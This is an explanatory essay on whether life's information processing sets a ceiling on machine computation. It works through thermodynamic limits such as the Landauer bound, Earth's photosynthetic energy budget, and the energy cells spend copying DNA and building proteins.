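# Whether biological computation sets a ceiling on machine computation

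## What is being limited, and in what units

Living things handle information. Cells copy their DNA and use it to build proteins, and in animals nerve cells pass signals to one another. Since about 2014 a handful of physicists, astronomers and biologists have treated this activity as computation and tried to estimate how many operations an organism, or all life on Earth, performs each second. The estimates are very large and naturally lead to comparisons with computers.

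The astronomer Gregory Laughlin made that comparison in a blog post, *the singularity* (2025). He put the copying of DNA by all life at about 3 × 10²⁹ bit operations a second, some 50,000 times his figure for all the world's computers in mid-2025. He expected machines to close the gap before long. Someone else could conclude from the same numbers that four billion years of evolution have reached roughly the limit of how much computing a planet can support. Whether that is right depends first on which quantity the figure would limit.

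### Rate, efficiency and supply

A rate ceiling is a limit on total operations per second, such as the claim that no collection of computers will ever exceed the 3 × 10²⁹ operations per second in Laughlin's estimate. An efficiency ceiling is a limit on operations per unit of energy, such as the claim that no engineered device will ever join two molecules, or flip a bit, with less energy than a cell uses to join two links of a protein. A supply ceiling is a limit on the power available for computing, such as the claim that machines on Earth can never draw more power than plants and algae capture from sunlight.

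A machine's computation rate, in operations per second, equals its efficiency, in operations per joule, multiplied by its power, in joules per second. If each operation uses 10⁻¹⁹ joules, then 10³⁰ operations per second need 10¹¹ watts. Increasing either efficiency or power tenfold while holding the other fixed increases the rate tenfold. A ceiling on the rate therefore requires limits on both efficiency and power, and an observed biological rate doesn't establish either limit.

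Biological performance also shows that something is possible without showing that nothing better is. In the same way, a horse galloping at 60 kilometres an hour gives no reason to think that a train cannot reach 300. Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, found that cells build proteins using not much more energy than a theoretical minimum, and far more efficiently than supercomputers perform bit operations. They still thought it conceivable that evolution, or a different origin of life, could have produced a chemical process that used even less energy. Proving that greater efficiency is impossible takes an argument that covers every device anyone could build, and arguments of that kind come from physics.

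### Joules, bits and FLOPs

A joule is about the energy it takes to lift an apple one metre. A watt is one joule per second, so watts measure how fast energy flows. A person at rest gives off roughly 100 watts.

A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1. Computers change bits with logic gates, small devices that each carry out one simple rule. The physicist Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* gives the standard examples. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, while an AND gate takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. These two gates, along with one that duplicates a bit, are enough to build any logical function. A bit operation is a change to a single bit, such as the switching of one gate.

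AI developers usually count in FLOPs instead. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers written in a binary form of scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the scale. FLOP/s means FLOPs per second. El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer on the June 2025 TOP500 list, ran at 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

One FLOP takes many bit operations, and the number depends on the precision. Schoolbook multiplication pairs every digit of one number with every digit of the other. The 16-bit format common in AI keeps 8 significant binary digits, which makes 64 pairings, not counting the additions. The 64-bit format of traditional scientific computing keeps 53, which makes 2,809. Laughlin's conversion of 100 bit operations per FLOP is therefore roughly the right order of magnitude for the AI chips he was counting, but much too low for 64-bit work.

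### How cells copy, and what powers the copying

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit called nucleotides, written A, C, G and T. It normally comes as two strands wound together. An A on one strand always pairs with a T on the other, and a C with a G, so each strand determines its partner. Before a cell divides, it replicates its DNA by separating the strands and building a new partner along each. Adding one nucleotide to a growing strand is one nucleotide operation, so copying one pair takes two operations, one for each new strand.

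Transcription, the copying of a stretch of DNA into RNA, also proceeds by nucleotide operations. RNA is a chain similar to DNA but usually has a single strand. Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, quote speeds of 18 to 42 letters a second for one of the enzymes that do this, and 100 from another source. Some RNA has its own function in the cell, and other RNA encodes a protein. In translation, a molecular machine called a ribosome moves along the protein-coding RNA three letters at a time, adding one amino acid to a growing chain for each triplet. Each addition is one amino acid operation. Life uses 20 standard amino acids, and an average protein in the data of Kempes and colleagues is 325 amino acids long.

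A molecule called ATP powers most work in cells, including copying. ATP releases energy when it loses one of its phosphate groups, and the cell then uses energy from food or light to put the group back. Kempes and colleagues use a value of 47.7 kilojoules per mole for the energy released. A mole is 6.02 × 10²³ molecules, so a single ATP molecule releases 47,700 ÷ (6.02 × 10²³), or about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

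The energy comes mostly from photosynthesis, in which plants, algae and some bacteria absorb sunlight and use it to make sugar from carbon dioxide and water. Nearly all other organisms live on that sugar, directly or indirectly.

### The Landauer bound

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit has a minimum price in heat. The price is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. At 300 kelvin, a warm room:

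1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The energy in one ATP molecule would cover about 28 such erasures, and one watt would cover 3.5 × 10²⁰ of them every second.

Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible starting states lead to one final state. But in an isolated physical system, different microscopic starting states always lead to different final ones, so the distinction between the old 0 and the old 1 must survive somewhere. As Lloyd explains, if it survives in another bit, the computer has only moved it. If it survives nowhere that anyone can keep track of, it has gone into the random motion of molecules, which is why erasure produces heat.

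A box containing a single gas molecule shows where the amount comes from. The molecule represents 0 when it is in the left half and 1 when it is in the right. Pushing a piston in from the right side to the middle erases the bit, because the molecule ends up on the left wherever it started. Compressing a one-molecule gas to half its volume at constant temperature takes kT ln 2 of work, and that energy leaves the box as heat.

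Physicists now use a more general form, which Kempes and colleagues state as a minimum work of kT × (S₀ − S₁), where S₀ and S₁ are the Shannon entropies of the state before and after the process. Shannon entropy measures how uncertain the state is. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of ln 2, and an erased bit has an entropy of zero, so the minimum work is kT ln 2, which is Landauer's figure. A bit with a 90% chance of being 0 starts with an entropy of only 0.325, so erasing it takes at least 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, less than half as much. The general form also sets a minimum for steps that don't erase bits, such as picking one amino acid out of 20.

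The bound applies only to operations that lose information. Lloyd notes that John von Neumann was wrong to guess, in the 1950s, that every logical operation must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy. A NOT gate loses no information, because its output determines its input. An AND gate loses information when it returns 0, since three different pairs of inputs give that output. Charles Bennett of IBM showed in 1973 that a programmer can rearrange any computation into steps that lose no information. Computing with such steps is called reversible computing, and the bound does not apply to them.

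Copying can be one of the steps that require no minimum energy dissipation. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett (2011) points out that writing data into a blank register is reversible, and gives the transcription of DNA into RNA as a natural example. Kempes and colleagues calculate a minimum energy for biological copying because they start from a random mixture of building blocks, which the cell has to put in order, rather than a blank register. Both treatments are sound, but they draw the boundary of the computation in different places.

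Real computers operate far above the bound. *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues, 2024) calls it "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers" because it assumes complete freedom in how a process runs. Real machines must finish on time and stay synchronized with a clock, and each constraint adds heat. The bound is still a true upper limit on how efficiently anything can erase information.

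### The Margolus–Levitin bound

Another limit concerns speed. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin proved that a physical system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy takes at least πħ/(2E) to move between two fully distinguishable states. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer must change state distinguishably to compute anything, so the bound applies to computers of every design.

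In quantum mechanics, a state is a weighted combination of parts with definite energies, and each part oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state now and the state at a later time t is a weighted sum of those oscillations, and the two states are fully distinguishable only when the sum is zero. To prove the bound, Margolus and Levitin applied the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for all x ≥ 0, to each term and showed that the sum cannot reach zero before t = πħ/2E. For a system with equal parts at energy 0 and energy 2E, the sum reaches zero at exactly that time, so no tighter bound is possible.

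With one joule, a system could flip back and forth between two states about 6 × 10³³ times a second. A long run through many different states, which is closer to what a computer does, can go at most half as fast. The paper therefore gives a limit of about 3 × 10³³ additional operations per second for each extra joule.

E is the energy present in the device while it works. The device need not use it up, so E does not determine how much heat the device gives off. In Lloyd's account, a computer can draw energy from a store such as a battery, use it in a logic gate, and return it when the operation is over. In principle the same joule could support 3 × 10³³ operations per second for a whole day, about 2.6 × 10³⁸ in all, without turning into heat. The Margolus–Levitin figure therefore limits the rate of operations for a given amount of energy present, and it would be a mistake to read it as operations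 per joule consumed or to divide it into a power supply in watts. The Landauer bound does limit energy efficiency, but only for steps that lose information.

### What counts as an operation in a cell

Both bounds apply to cells as well as chips, but on a chip it is clear what to count, because engineers decide in advance which voltages stand for 0 and 1. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, call this assignment a decoding map and observe that cells, brains and insect colonies come without one, so the scientist has to supply it. Different maps turn the same physical events into different computations, and some systems have infinitely many possible interpretations. Wolpert and Korbel argue that a system that can imitate a universal computer can run any program, so an observer who considers only the starting states that encode one program can describe the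 whole system as a machine for that program.

Philosophers have a related difficulty saying what separates a calculator from a rock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes this question as harder than it looks. Wolpert and colleagues report no consensus on how to define the computation that an arbitrary physical system performs.

Kempes and colleagues use a working criterion: something a cell does counts as computing when it dependably gives the same result each time, and the case is strongest when a digital operation can clearly model it. Translation clearly qualifies, because the same RNA yields the same protein nearly every time. Most of what a cell does is harder to classify. One chemical may take part in many reactions of a metabolic network, and each higher level of organisation, from the cell to the organ to the social group, contains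 the computations of the levels below it. Kempes and colleagues therefore count only a few of the simplest processes. They add that no choice of which part of the cell to call the computer is right or wrong, since different choices answer different scientific questions.

A more basic objection comes from a forum post, *Oversimplification when generalizing from DNA*, which argues that DNA and RNA are physical objects whose effects come from collisions and chemical reactions in three-dimensional space, and that nothing is performing logical operations on a string of bits. Much DNA matters because of what binds to it, whether or not the cell ever transcribes it. The criterion of Kempes and colleagues still works for copying, where a string does go in and a string does come out. It helps little with the rest of the cell's chemistry, where published estimates differ in what they count. Lloyd and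 Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, count any elementary molecular change with a biological function as a "bio-op", including the making of ATP. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, regard making ATP as arguably not informational, although it powers processes that are. Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, starts from the collective emission of light by protein fibres inside cells.

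The choice of unit matters even for a single protein. Building a chain of 325 amino acids counts as 325 amino acid operations, 975 letters of RNA read, or about 1,400 bits written, since a choice among 20 amino acids carries log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. The spread is far wider for a brain. For the same brain activity, Lloyd and Reilly get about 10¹⁹ operations a second by counting each signalling molecule that binds at a synapse (the junction between two nerve cells), 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ by counting the firing of neurons or synapses, and a few times 10¹² by counting only the information in the pulses that neurons send. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that brains do no floating-point arithmetic, so any figure in FLOPs is a translation. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) finds published values a hundredfold apart and attributes the spread to the lack of any canonical answer.

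Laughlin's ratio of 50,000 depends on choices like these. He counted each copied pair of DNA letters as ten bit operations and each FLOP as 100. Comparing pairs copied directly with FLOPs increases life's lead to 500,000. Neither ratio by itself sets a limit on machines. Establishing a limit would require identifying an operation that cells and machines both perform, and explaining why machines could not perform it faster or more efficiently than cells.

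Energy offers a partial way round the problem, because every unit that an author might choose has some cost in joules. Scharf and Witkowski write the constraint as

operations per second ≤ εP ÷ (α kT ln 2)

where P is the power flowing into the system, ε is the share of it that reaches the process in usable form, and α is the number of times the Landauer bound that each step costs. If one watt reaches a process at 300 kelvin and each step costs ten times the bound, the process can manage at most 3.5 × 10¹⁹ steps a second. The true rate may be much lower, since a cell with energy to spare still adds no amino acids when no ribosome is ready to add them. But a claimed rate that needs more power than the system receives is wrong whatever its author chose to count, and for life on Earth the power received is something that biologists can estimate separately.

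## Setting the energy budget: sunlight and photosynthesis

Nearly all the energy available to life arrives as sunlight. A square metre facing the Sun at Earth's distance receives about 1,360 watts. Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc of 1.27 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so it receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts in total. Clouds and air reflect or absorb about half of this. *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement* (Blankenship, Tiede and Barber, 2011) gives a yearly average of about 170 watts per square metre at the surface, which comes to about 9 × 10¹⁶ watts over the whole globe.

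### From sunlight to stored carbon

Biologists measure photosynthesis by the mass of carbon that organisms fix, or take from carbon dioxide to make sugar. The total is gross production. Plants and algae respire roughly half of it, meaning that they break the sugar down again to power their own cells. The rest becomes new leaves, wood, roots and microbes, and is called net production. A common round figure for net production is 100 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and respiring or burning that material releases about 40 kilojoules per gram of carbon:

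10¹⁷ g × 40,000 J/g ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷ s) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁴ watts

This is under 0.1% of the sunlight reaching Earth, and about 0.15% of what reaches the surface.

The energy per gram of carbon is well established. *The metabolic rate of the biosphere and its components* (Hoehler, Mankel and colleagues, 2023) uses values equivalent to 40 kilojoules for matter from land and 37 for matter from the sea.

The mass of carbon is harder to estimate, especially on land, where vegetation models give 43 to 76 billion tonnes a year. Graven, Warren and colleagues (2024), in *Bomb radiocarbon evidence for strong global carbon uptake and turnover*, tested such models against the radioactive carbon that nuclear weapons tests had added to the air. Between 1963 and 1967, when there were no significant tests, the stratosphere lost about 200 × 10²⁶ atoms of it. The lower atmosphere gained about 40 × 10²⁶ and the ocean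 about 80 × 10²⁶. Plants and soils must have taken up the rest, which Graven and colleagues put at 86 × 10²⁶. In the one climate model that tracks radiocarbon explicitly, plants and soils took up less than half as much, and in most of the other models examined they also took up too little. Matching the observations required net production on land of at least 63 billion tonnes in 1965. Adding 30% for growth since then gives at least 80 billion tonnes today. That last step is the weakest, because the 30% is an estimate of how much gross production grew over the whole twentieth century.

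For the ocean, satellites record the colour of the water, which shows how much light the drifting algae and bacteria called phytoplankton absorb. Silsbe, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Global declines in net primary production in the ocean color era*, used 25 years of these records to obtain an average of 56.8 billion tonnes a year. Combining this with the 80 billion tonnes on land gives:

(80 × 10¹⁵ × 40,000 + 56.8 × 10¹⁵ × 37,000) ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁴ watts

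With the lowest model figure for land, the total would be 1.2 × 10¹⁴ watts. The round figure of 1.3 × 10¹⁴ watts is therefore about right, but probably a little low. Production is also fairly stable. According to Duke University's *A tale of two biospheres*, net production between 2003 and 2021 grew by 0.20 billion tonnes a year on land and shrank by 0.12 billion in the ocean, a net increase of less than 0.1% a year.

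Other published budgets have the same order of magnitude. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives about 10¹⁴ watts for net production. *Electrical energy storage with engineered biological systems* gives 130 terawatts (a terawatt is 10¹² watts), the same as the estimate above, but for gross production, based on 120 billion tonnes of carbon. Its net figure for land, 38 terawatts from 60 billion tonnes, implies only 20 kilojoules per gram of carbon. Respiration releases twice that, so the 38 terawatts is probably too low.

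### The metabolic rate of the biosphere

Net production leaves out the energy that plants and algae themselves use. Their cells also copy DNA and build proteins, so a budget for all life has to start from gross production.

Hoehler and colleagues began with the light that drives photosynthesis. For land plants, they divided gross production by the greatest number of carbon atoms that plants fix per photon, 0.053, and multiplied by the average energy of the photons:

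4.0 × 10⁸ mol/s ÷ 0.053 × 2.1 × 10⁵ J/mol ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁵ watts

A similar calculation for the ocean, starting from net production, gave 1,200 terawatts. The total of 2,800 terawatts is about 3% of the sunlight at the surface. This total excludes light that organisms absorb but immediately lose as heat or fluorescence.

They then calculated that organisms release 280 terawatts of chemical energy by respiring the carbon, a tenth of the light energy. Photosynthetic organisms release 170 terawatts of this, and the organisms that live on them release the other 110, mostly in the open ocean (57 terawatts) and in soils (50). Human bodies use about 1 terawatt, while human technology, including data centres, uses 18.5. Chemical energy from rocks would add only 0.035 terawatts, even if microbes used all the hydrogen, methane, sulphide and iron that Hoehler and colleagues counted.

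The 2,800 and 280 terawatts are the same energy at two stages, so adding them would count it twice. Plants and algae respire most of the difference between the 280 terawatts and the 130 to 170 terawatts of net production. Consumers eat what remains, so their 110 terawatts should in principle be close to net production. The figure is lower partly because fires and the wood trade remove some plant matter, and partly because Hoehler and colleagues used lower estimates of carbon flow. If Graven and colleagues are right about growth on land, the estimate for consumers is probably too low.

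Lloyd and Reilly use a shorter method. They assume that living things receive 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and that photosynthesis captures 1 to 3% of it as chemical energy, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ watts. That percentage is too high for the planet as a whole. *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications* gives 1 to 3% as the measured efficiency of crops, whereas gross production of 280 terawatts is only 0.3% of the sunlight at the surface. The range still contains this better figure because its lower end also assumes far less sunlight than the surface receives, but its upper end is more than three times gross production.

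An organism's mass is not a reliable measure of how much energy it uses. Phytoplankton capture 2.3 watts of light per gram of carbon in their bodies and replace their mass 88 times a year on average. Microbes buried more than ten centimetres deep in the seabed contain almost eight times as much carbon in total, but they use only 0.00002 watts per gram and replace their mass about once a century. Each of these cells uses 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ watts, enough to remake at most about one ATP molecule a second. Multiplying the mass of all living matter on Earth by the growth rate of well-fed laboratory bacteria therefore greatly overestimates biological activity.

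### Where photosynthesis loses energy

*Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield* (Zhu, Long and Ort, 2010) calculates the minimum energy loss at each stage between sunlight and plant matter, for a leaf at 30 °C. It gives separate calculations for C3 plants, such as soybeans and rice, which first fix carbon into a three-carbon molecule, and C4 plants, such as maize and sugarcane, which first fix it into a four-carbon one.

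| Stage | Energy left in C3 plants (%) | Energy left in C4 plants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight on the leaf | 100 | 100 |
| After removing unusable wavelengths | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| After reflection and transmission | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| After excess photon energy turns to heat | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| After thermodynamic losses in separating charge | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| After making carbohydrate | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| After photorespiration | 6.5 | 8.5 |
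| After respiration | 4.6 | 6.0 |

The biggest single loss comes first, because plants use only light with wavelengths between about 400 and 700 nanometres, roughly the visible range, and more than half of the Sun's energy lies outside it. Within that range, a blue photon carries 75% more energy than a red one, but chlorophyll loses the difference as heat before any chemistry begins.

Photorespiration starts when Rubisco, the enzyme that attaches carbon dioxide to a sugar, reacts with oxygen instead. *Not just Rubisco* describes the enzyme as relatively slow and prone to this reaction. *Shortcutting photorespiration* explains that one product is a two-carbon molecule that cannot directly re-enter the cycle and can inhibit the plant's metabolism. Converting it back into something useful takes energy. In the table, C3 plants lose almost half of their remaining energy to photorespiration. C4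 plants avoid this loss by concentrating carbon dioxide around Rubisco, but the extra chemistry also uses energy, so they have less left than C3 plants after making carbohydrate.

The table doesn't include saturation. In strong light a leaf absorbs more photons than it can use to fix carbon, and it sheds the surplus as heat. According to *Shifting the Sun*, saturation and protective reactions set in at only 3 to 4% of full sunlight, and in land plants photosynthesis stops getting faster at roughly 50 to 70%. Rubisco is often the bottleneck. *Adapting C4 photosynthesis to atmospheric change and increasing productivity* reports that sorghum and sugarcane fixed carbon faster in bright light when genetically modified to contain more Rubisco. The modified sorghum also grew better in a field trial, as did the modified sugarcane in a greenhouse. So evolution and plant breeding had not maximized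 growth under those conditions, even with the existing enzyme.

Real plants fall well below the theoretical limits of 4.6 and 6%. Blankenship and colleagues report that crops usually store no more than 1% of a year's sunlight, though C3 plants have reached 3.5% and C4 plants 4.3% during rapid growth. Microscopic algae in bioreactors store about 3% over a year and perhaps 5 to 7% in short bursts. The soybean crop that Zhu and colleagues analysed converted about 1.5% over its growing season. The Ort Lab gives a range across crop types of 2.8 to 6.6% of usable light, or about 1.4 to 3.2% of full sunlight. *Here comes the sun* reports that plants usually fall short of the theoretical maximum by a factor of four or five. The global average is lower still because so much of the surface is desert, ice or nutrient-poor ocean.

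### Plants compared with solar panels

Solar panels and leaves both turn sunlight into a form of energy that something else can use. Manufacturers quote a panel's efficiency as electrical power out divided by sunlight in, measured under strong light and with no storage. A crop's efficiency is the energy in a year's harvest, which is what remains after the plant has built and maintained itself, divided by a year's sunlight. A direct comparison of the two numbers is therefore biased in the panel's favor.

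Blankenship and colleagues made the comparison fairer by having the panel make fuel as well. The electricity goes to an electrolyser, which splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. This takes 1.23 electronvolts, almost exactly the 1.24 that photosynthesis stores when it makes carbohydrate. In 2011 a typical commercial silicon panel was 18% efficient. Changes in the angle of the Sun reduced its yearly average to 95% of that, and a good electrolyser was 80% efficient:

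0.18 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 14%

Mismatched voltages between the panel and the electrolyser could lower the 14% to 10 or 11%, which is still about ten times what a crop stores in a year and more than three times the annual figure for algae. Many panels now on sale are 22% efficient, and using one would raise the 14% to about 17%.

Plants still have the advantages of assembling and replicating themselves and making complex carbon compounds, whereas the electrolyser makes only hydrogen. The calculation also leaves out the energy needed to manufacture the panels, but manufacturing would have to use about nine-tenths of their output to reduce their efficiency to that of a crop. Computers run on electricity, so a panel that powers one directly avoids the energy losses of making fuel.

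Solar panels also have a higher theoretical efficiency limit than photosynthesis. A cell made from a single light-absorbing material can in theory convert about 32% of sunlight to electricity, and more elaborate designs up to 66%. Blankenship and colleagues give a theoretical limit of about 12% for photosynthesis, before unavoidable losses in real plants reduce it to Zhu's figures. One reason is that photosynthesis uses two light-absorbing systems in series that compete for the same part of the spectrum, which nearly halves its efficiency. Blankenship and colleagues suggest that photosynthetic organisms may have inherited some of their poorly matched chemistry from ancestors that did not photosynthesise. Natural selection also favours reproduction over yield, and a plant can do well by shading its neighbours even if the whole field produces less.

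This is strong evidence against a supply ceiling at the level of photosynthesis. In average surface sunlight of 170 watts per square metre, the 2011 panel would produce 170 × 0.18 × 0.95 ≈ 29 watts per square metre. Matching the 1.3 × 10¹⁴ watts of net production would take about 4.5 million square kilometres of panels, or 3% of the world's land. Nobody has built anything close to that, and cost, materials or politics may prevent it, but the energy that plants store does not. Machines can also run on nuclear power, which does not depend on sunlight.

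### The energy test

The budget makes it possible to check any claimed rate of biological operations:

1. Write down the claimed rate, and specify which organisms and which operations it covers.
2. Find the energy that each operation uses up, in joules.
3. Multiply the two to get the power required.
4. Compare the result with the average power available to the same organisms for the same kind of work.

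All life has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ watts available for chemistry outside photosynthesis, and organisms that do not photosynthesise have about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ watts. If a count of computation includes the steps by which light drives photosynthesis, the budget is the full 2.8 × 10¹⁵ watts. Power should be averaged over at least a year, because organisms can run for a while on stored energy. Since the inputs are uncertain, a claim that requires only 20 or 30% more power than the budget is not clearly wrong.

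If life performed 10³⁴ chemical steps a second outside photosynthesis, each using the energy of one ATP molecule (8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules), it would need 10³⁴ × 8 × 10⁻²⁰ = 8 × 10¹⁴ watts. That is almost three times the budget, so the rate must be lower. A rate of 10³³ would need 8 × 10¹³ watts, which fits the budget, but this one kind of step would then use nearly 30% of life's energy, which would need separate evidence. Fitting the budget is only weak evidence for a rate, because any lower rate would fit too.

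The second step is the most likely to mislead, because an operation doesn't necessarily use up all the energy it involves. Breaking a typical covalent bond takes about 2 electronvolts, or 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and dividing 2.8 × 10¹⁴ watts by that gives about 9 × 10³² bonds a second. But most reactions in a cell break some bonds and form others, and forming the new bonds releases much of the energy that breaking the old ones took. If a reaction loses only 0.2 electronvolts overall, the same power supports ten times as many reactions a second. Lloyd and Reilly divide by bond energies to count their bio-ops, so their result is a rough estimate and not an upper limit.

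Even the heat from erasing a bit need not be a permanent loss. Wolpert (2018), in *The free energy requirements of biological organisms; implications for evolution*, points out that erasure can be thermodynamically reversible. In the one-molecule box, after a piston has squeezed the molecule into the left half, the molecule can slowly push the piston back. This returns the kT ln 2 of work, using heat from the surroundings, and makes the bit random again. The test therefore needs the net energy lost over the whole process, after subtracting anything the cell recovers later.

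Wolpert also separates the energy an organism needs for computation from the energy it needs for what he calls labour, such as moving, growing, and making or breaking chemical bonds. Both draw on the same supply of sunlight, so only part of it is available for computation. For many biological steps, the two are hard to separate. When a cell extends a strand of DNA, it selects one of four nucleotides and forms a chemical bond, and the energy released in that reaction drives both.

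## Finding the energy cost of one copying step

The energy test requires an estimate of how much energy each operation uses. Biologists can estimate this best for copying, because they know roughly how many ATP molecules a cell uses for each amino acid it adds to a protein or each letter it adds to DNA. Kempes and colleagues compared that energy with the least that any physical process would need to write the same sequence. Cells used 26 times the minimum for proteins and 165 times the minimum for DNA. Ratios like these are the main support for the popular idea that cells compute close to the limits of physics.

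### The least energy for choosing an amino acid

Kempes and colleagues treat the ribosome's work as writing a string. The amino acids start in random order and end in the one order the protein requires. The calculation leaves out the energy of chemical bonds, the folding of the protein and the three-dimensional positions of the molecules. It counts only the drop in Shannon entropy from S₀ to S₁, so the minimum work is kT × (S₀ − S₁).

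Suppose that all 20 kinds of amino acid are equally common. A random string of 325, the length of an average protein, then has 20³²⁵ equally likely forms. Its entropy is the natural logarithm of that number, 325 × ln 20, or about 974. The finished protein has only one form, so its entropy is zero. At 300 kelvin kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which gives:

974 × 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 4.03 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per protein

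4.03 × 10⁻¹⁸ ÷ 325 ≈ 1.24 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per amino acid

The second figure is kT ln 20. It equals the Landauer bound for erasing 4.3 bits, the information in a choice among 20 options.

A real cell takes molecules out of a pool, and Kempes and colleagues show in an appendix that this leads to the same answer. Let the pool contain N amino acids, of which nᵢ are of kind i. If every order is equally likely, the pool's entropy is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable orders, N! ÷ (n₁! n₂! … n₂₀!). Taking out the amino acids for one protein, νᵢ of each kind, leaves a smaller pool with fewer possible orders. When the pool is much larger than the protein, its entropy falls by

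S₀ − S₁ ≈ −Σ νᵢ ln αᵢ

where αᵢ = nᵢ/N is the fraction of the pool that is of kind i. If every fraction is 1/20, each amino acid contributes ln 20, as before. If the fractions differ, rare amino acids cost more. One that makes up 1% of the pool needs at least kT ln 100, or 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and one that makes up 10% needs half as much.

### What the ribosome spends

Adding one amino acid to a protein takes the energy of four ATP molecules. The cell uses half of this energy to attach the amino acid to a transfer RNA, a small molecule that carries it to the ribosome, and the other half to join it to the protein chain.

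4 × 47,700 ÷ (6.02 × 10²³) ≈ 3.17 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules

3.17 × 10⁻¹⁹ ÷ 1.24 × 10⁻²⁰ ≈ 26

Each ATP is worth about 6.4 times the minimum, so the ratio is proportional to the number of ATP molecules counted as part of the computation. Kempes and colleagues note that loading the transfer RNA could count as preparation, which would leave two ATP and a ratio of 13. Starting the computation at the DNA would instead add the energy used to make the RNA. That takes one or two ATP per letter, or three to six per amino acid, and raises the ratio to between 45 and 64. But this assigns all the energy for making an RNA molecule to a single protein, and cells usually translate each RNA several times. If ribosomes read it ten times, the RNA adds at most 0.6 ATP per amino acid, and the ratio is no more than about 29.

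The minimum also depends on the assumed pool of amino acids:

| What the calculation assumes | Minimum per amino acid (joules) | Cell's cost (joules) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, evenly mixed pool; four ATP | 1.24 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3.17 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 26 |
| Same pool; two ATP | 1.24 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 13 |
| Same pool; four ATP plus RNA used once | 1.24 × 10⁻²⁰ | 5.5 to 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 45 to 64 |
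| Pool with exactly the amino acids needed; four ATP | 1.19 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3.17 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 27 |
| Every molecule distinguishable from every other; four ATP | 1.99 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3.17 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 16 |
| Protein all of one kind except for a single amino acid; four ATP | 7.4 × 10⁻²³ | 3.17 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4,300 |

Treating every molecule as distinguishable is a rough way to allow for the work of gathering scattered molecules into a line. Kempes and colleagues think it still underestimates that work, so the ribosome may use less than 16 times the true minimum. The protein in the last row is artificial. Only the position of the odd amino acid is left to choose, so the minimum is tiny, but a ribosome would still use four ATP per link.

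These figures are for a single ribosome. In a whole cell, proteins wear out, and some translation only replaces them. If r is the share of translation that goes to replacement, each amino acid that contributes to growth takes 3.17 × 10⁻¹⁹ ÷ (1 − r) joules. With r at 90%, that is 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or 260 times the minimum. Kempes and colleagues found that replacement takes up most translation in the smallest bacteria, which use over ten times as much energy per useful amino acid as the largest. In yeast, mammalian cells and the largest bacteria, the energy per useful amino acid is close to that for the ribosome alone.

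The energy test is based on the energy the cell actually uses, so uncertainty about the minimum doesn't affect it. Protein synthesis uses about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per amino acid, or more if the count leaves out replacement.

### What copying DNA costs

DNA has four letters, so the same reasoning gives a minimum of kT ln 4, or 5.74 × 10⁻²¹ joules per letter. Kempes and colleagues put the cell's cost at 12 ATP:

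12 × 47,700 ÷ (6.02 × 10²³) ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules

This is 165 times the minimum. The ratio stays the same if the pool contains exactly the letters needed, but falls to 16 if every nucleotide is treated as distinguishable.

The figure of 12 ATP deserves more scrutiny than the choice of pool. For RNA, the same paper uses one or two ATP per letter, although the joining reaction is nearly identical. In both cases a nucleotide arrives with three phosphate groups and loses two. At one or two ATP, adding a letter takes 14 to 28 times the minimum energy, which is about as efficient as the ribosome. The higher figure for DNA presumably includes other work, such as making the nucleotides, unwinding the double strand and correcting errors. An energy test of DNA replication can reasonably use either figure if it specifies which work is included, but the results will differ at least sixfold.

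### Whether copying has to cost energy

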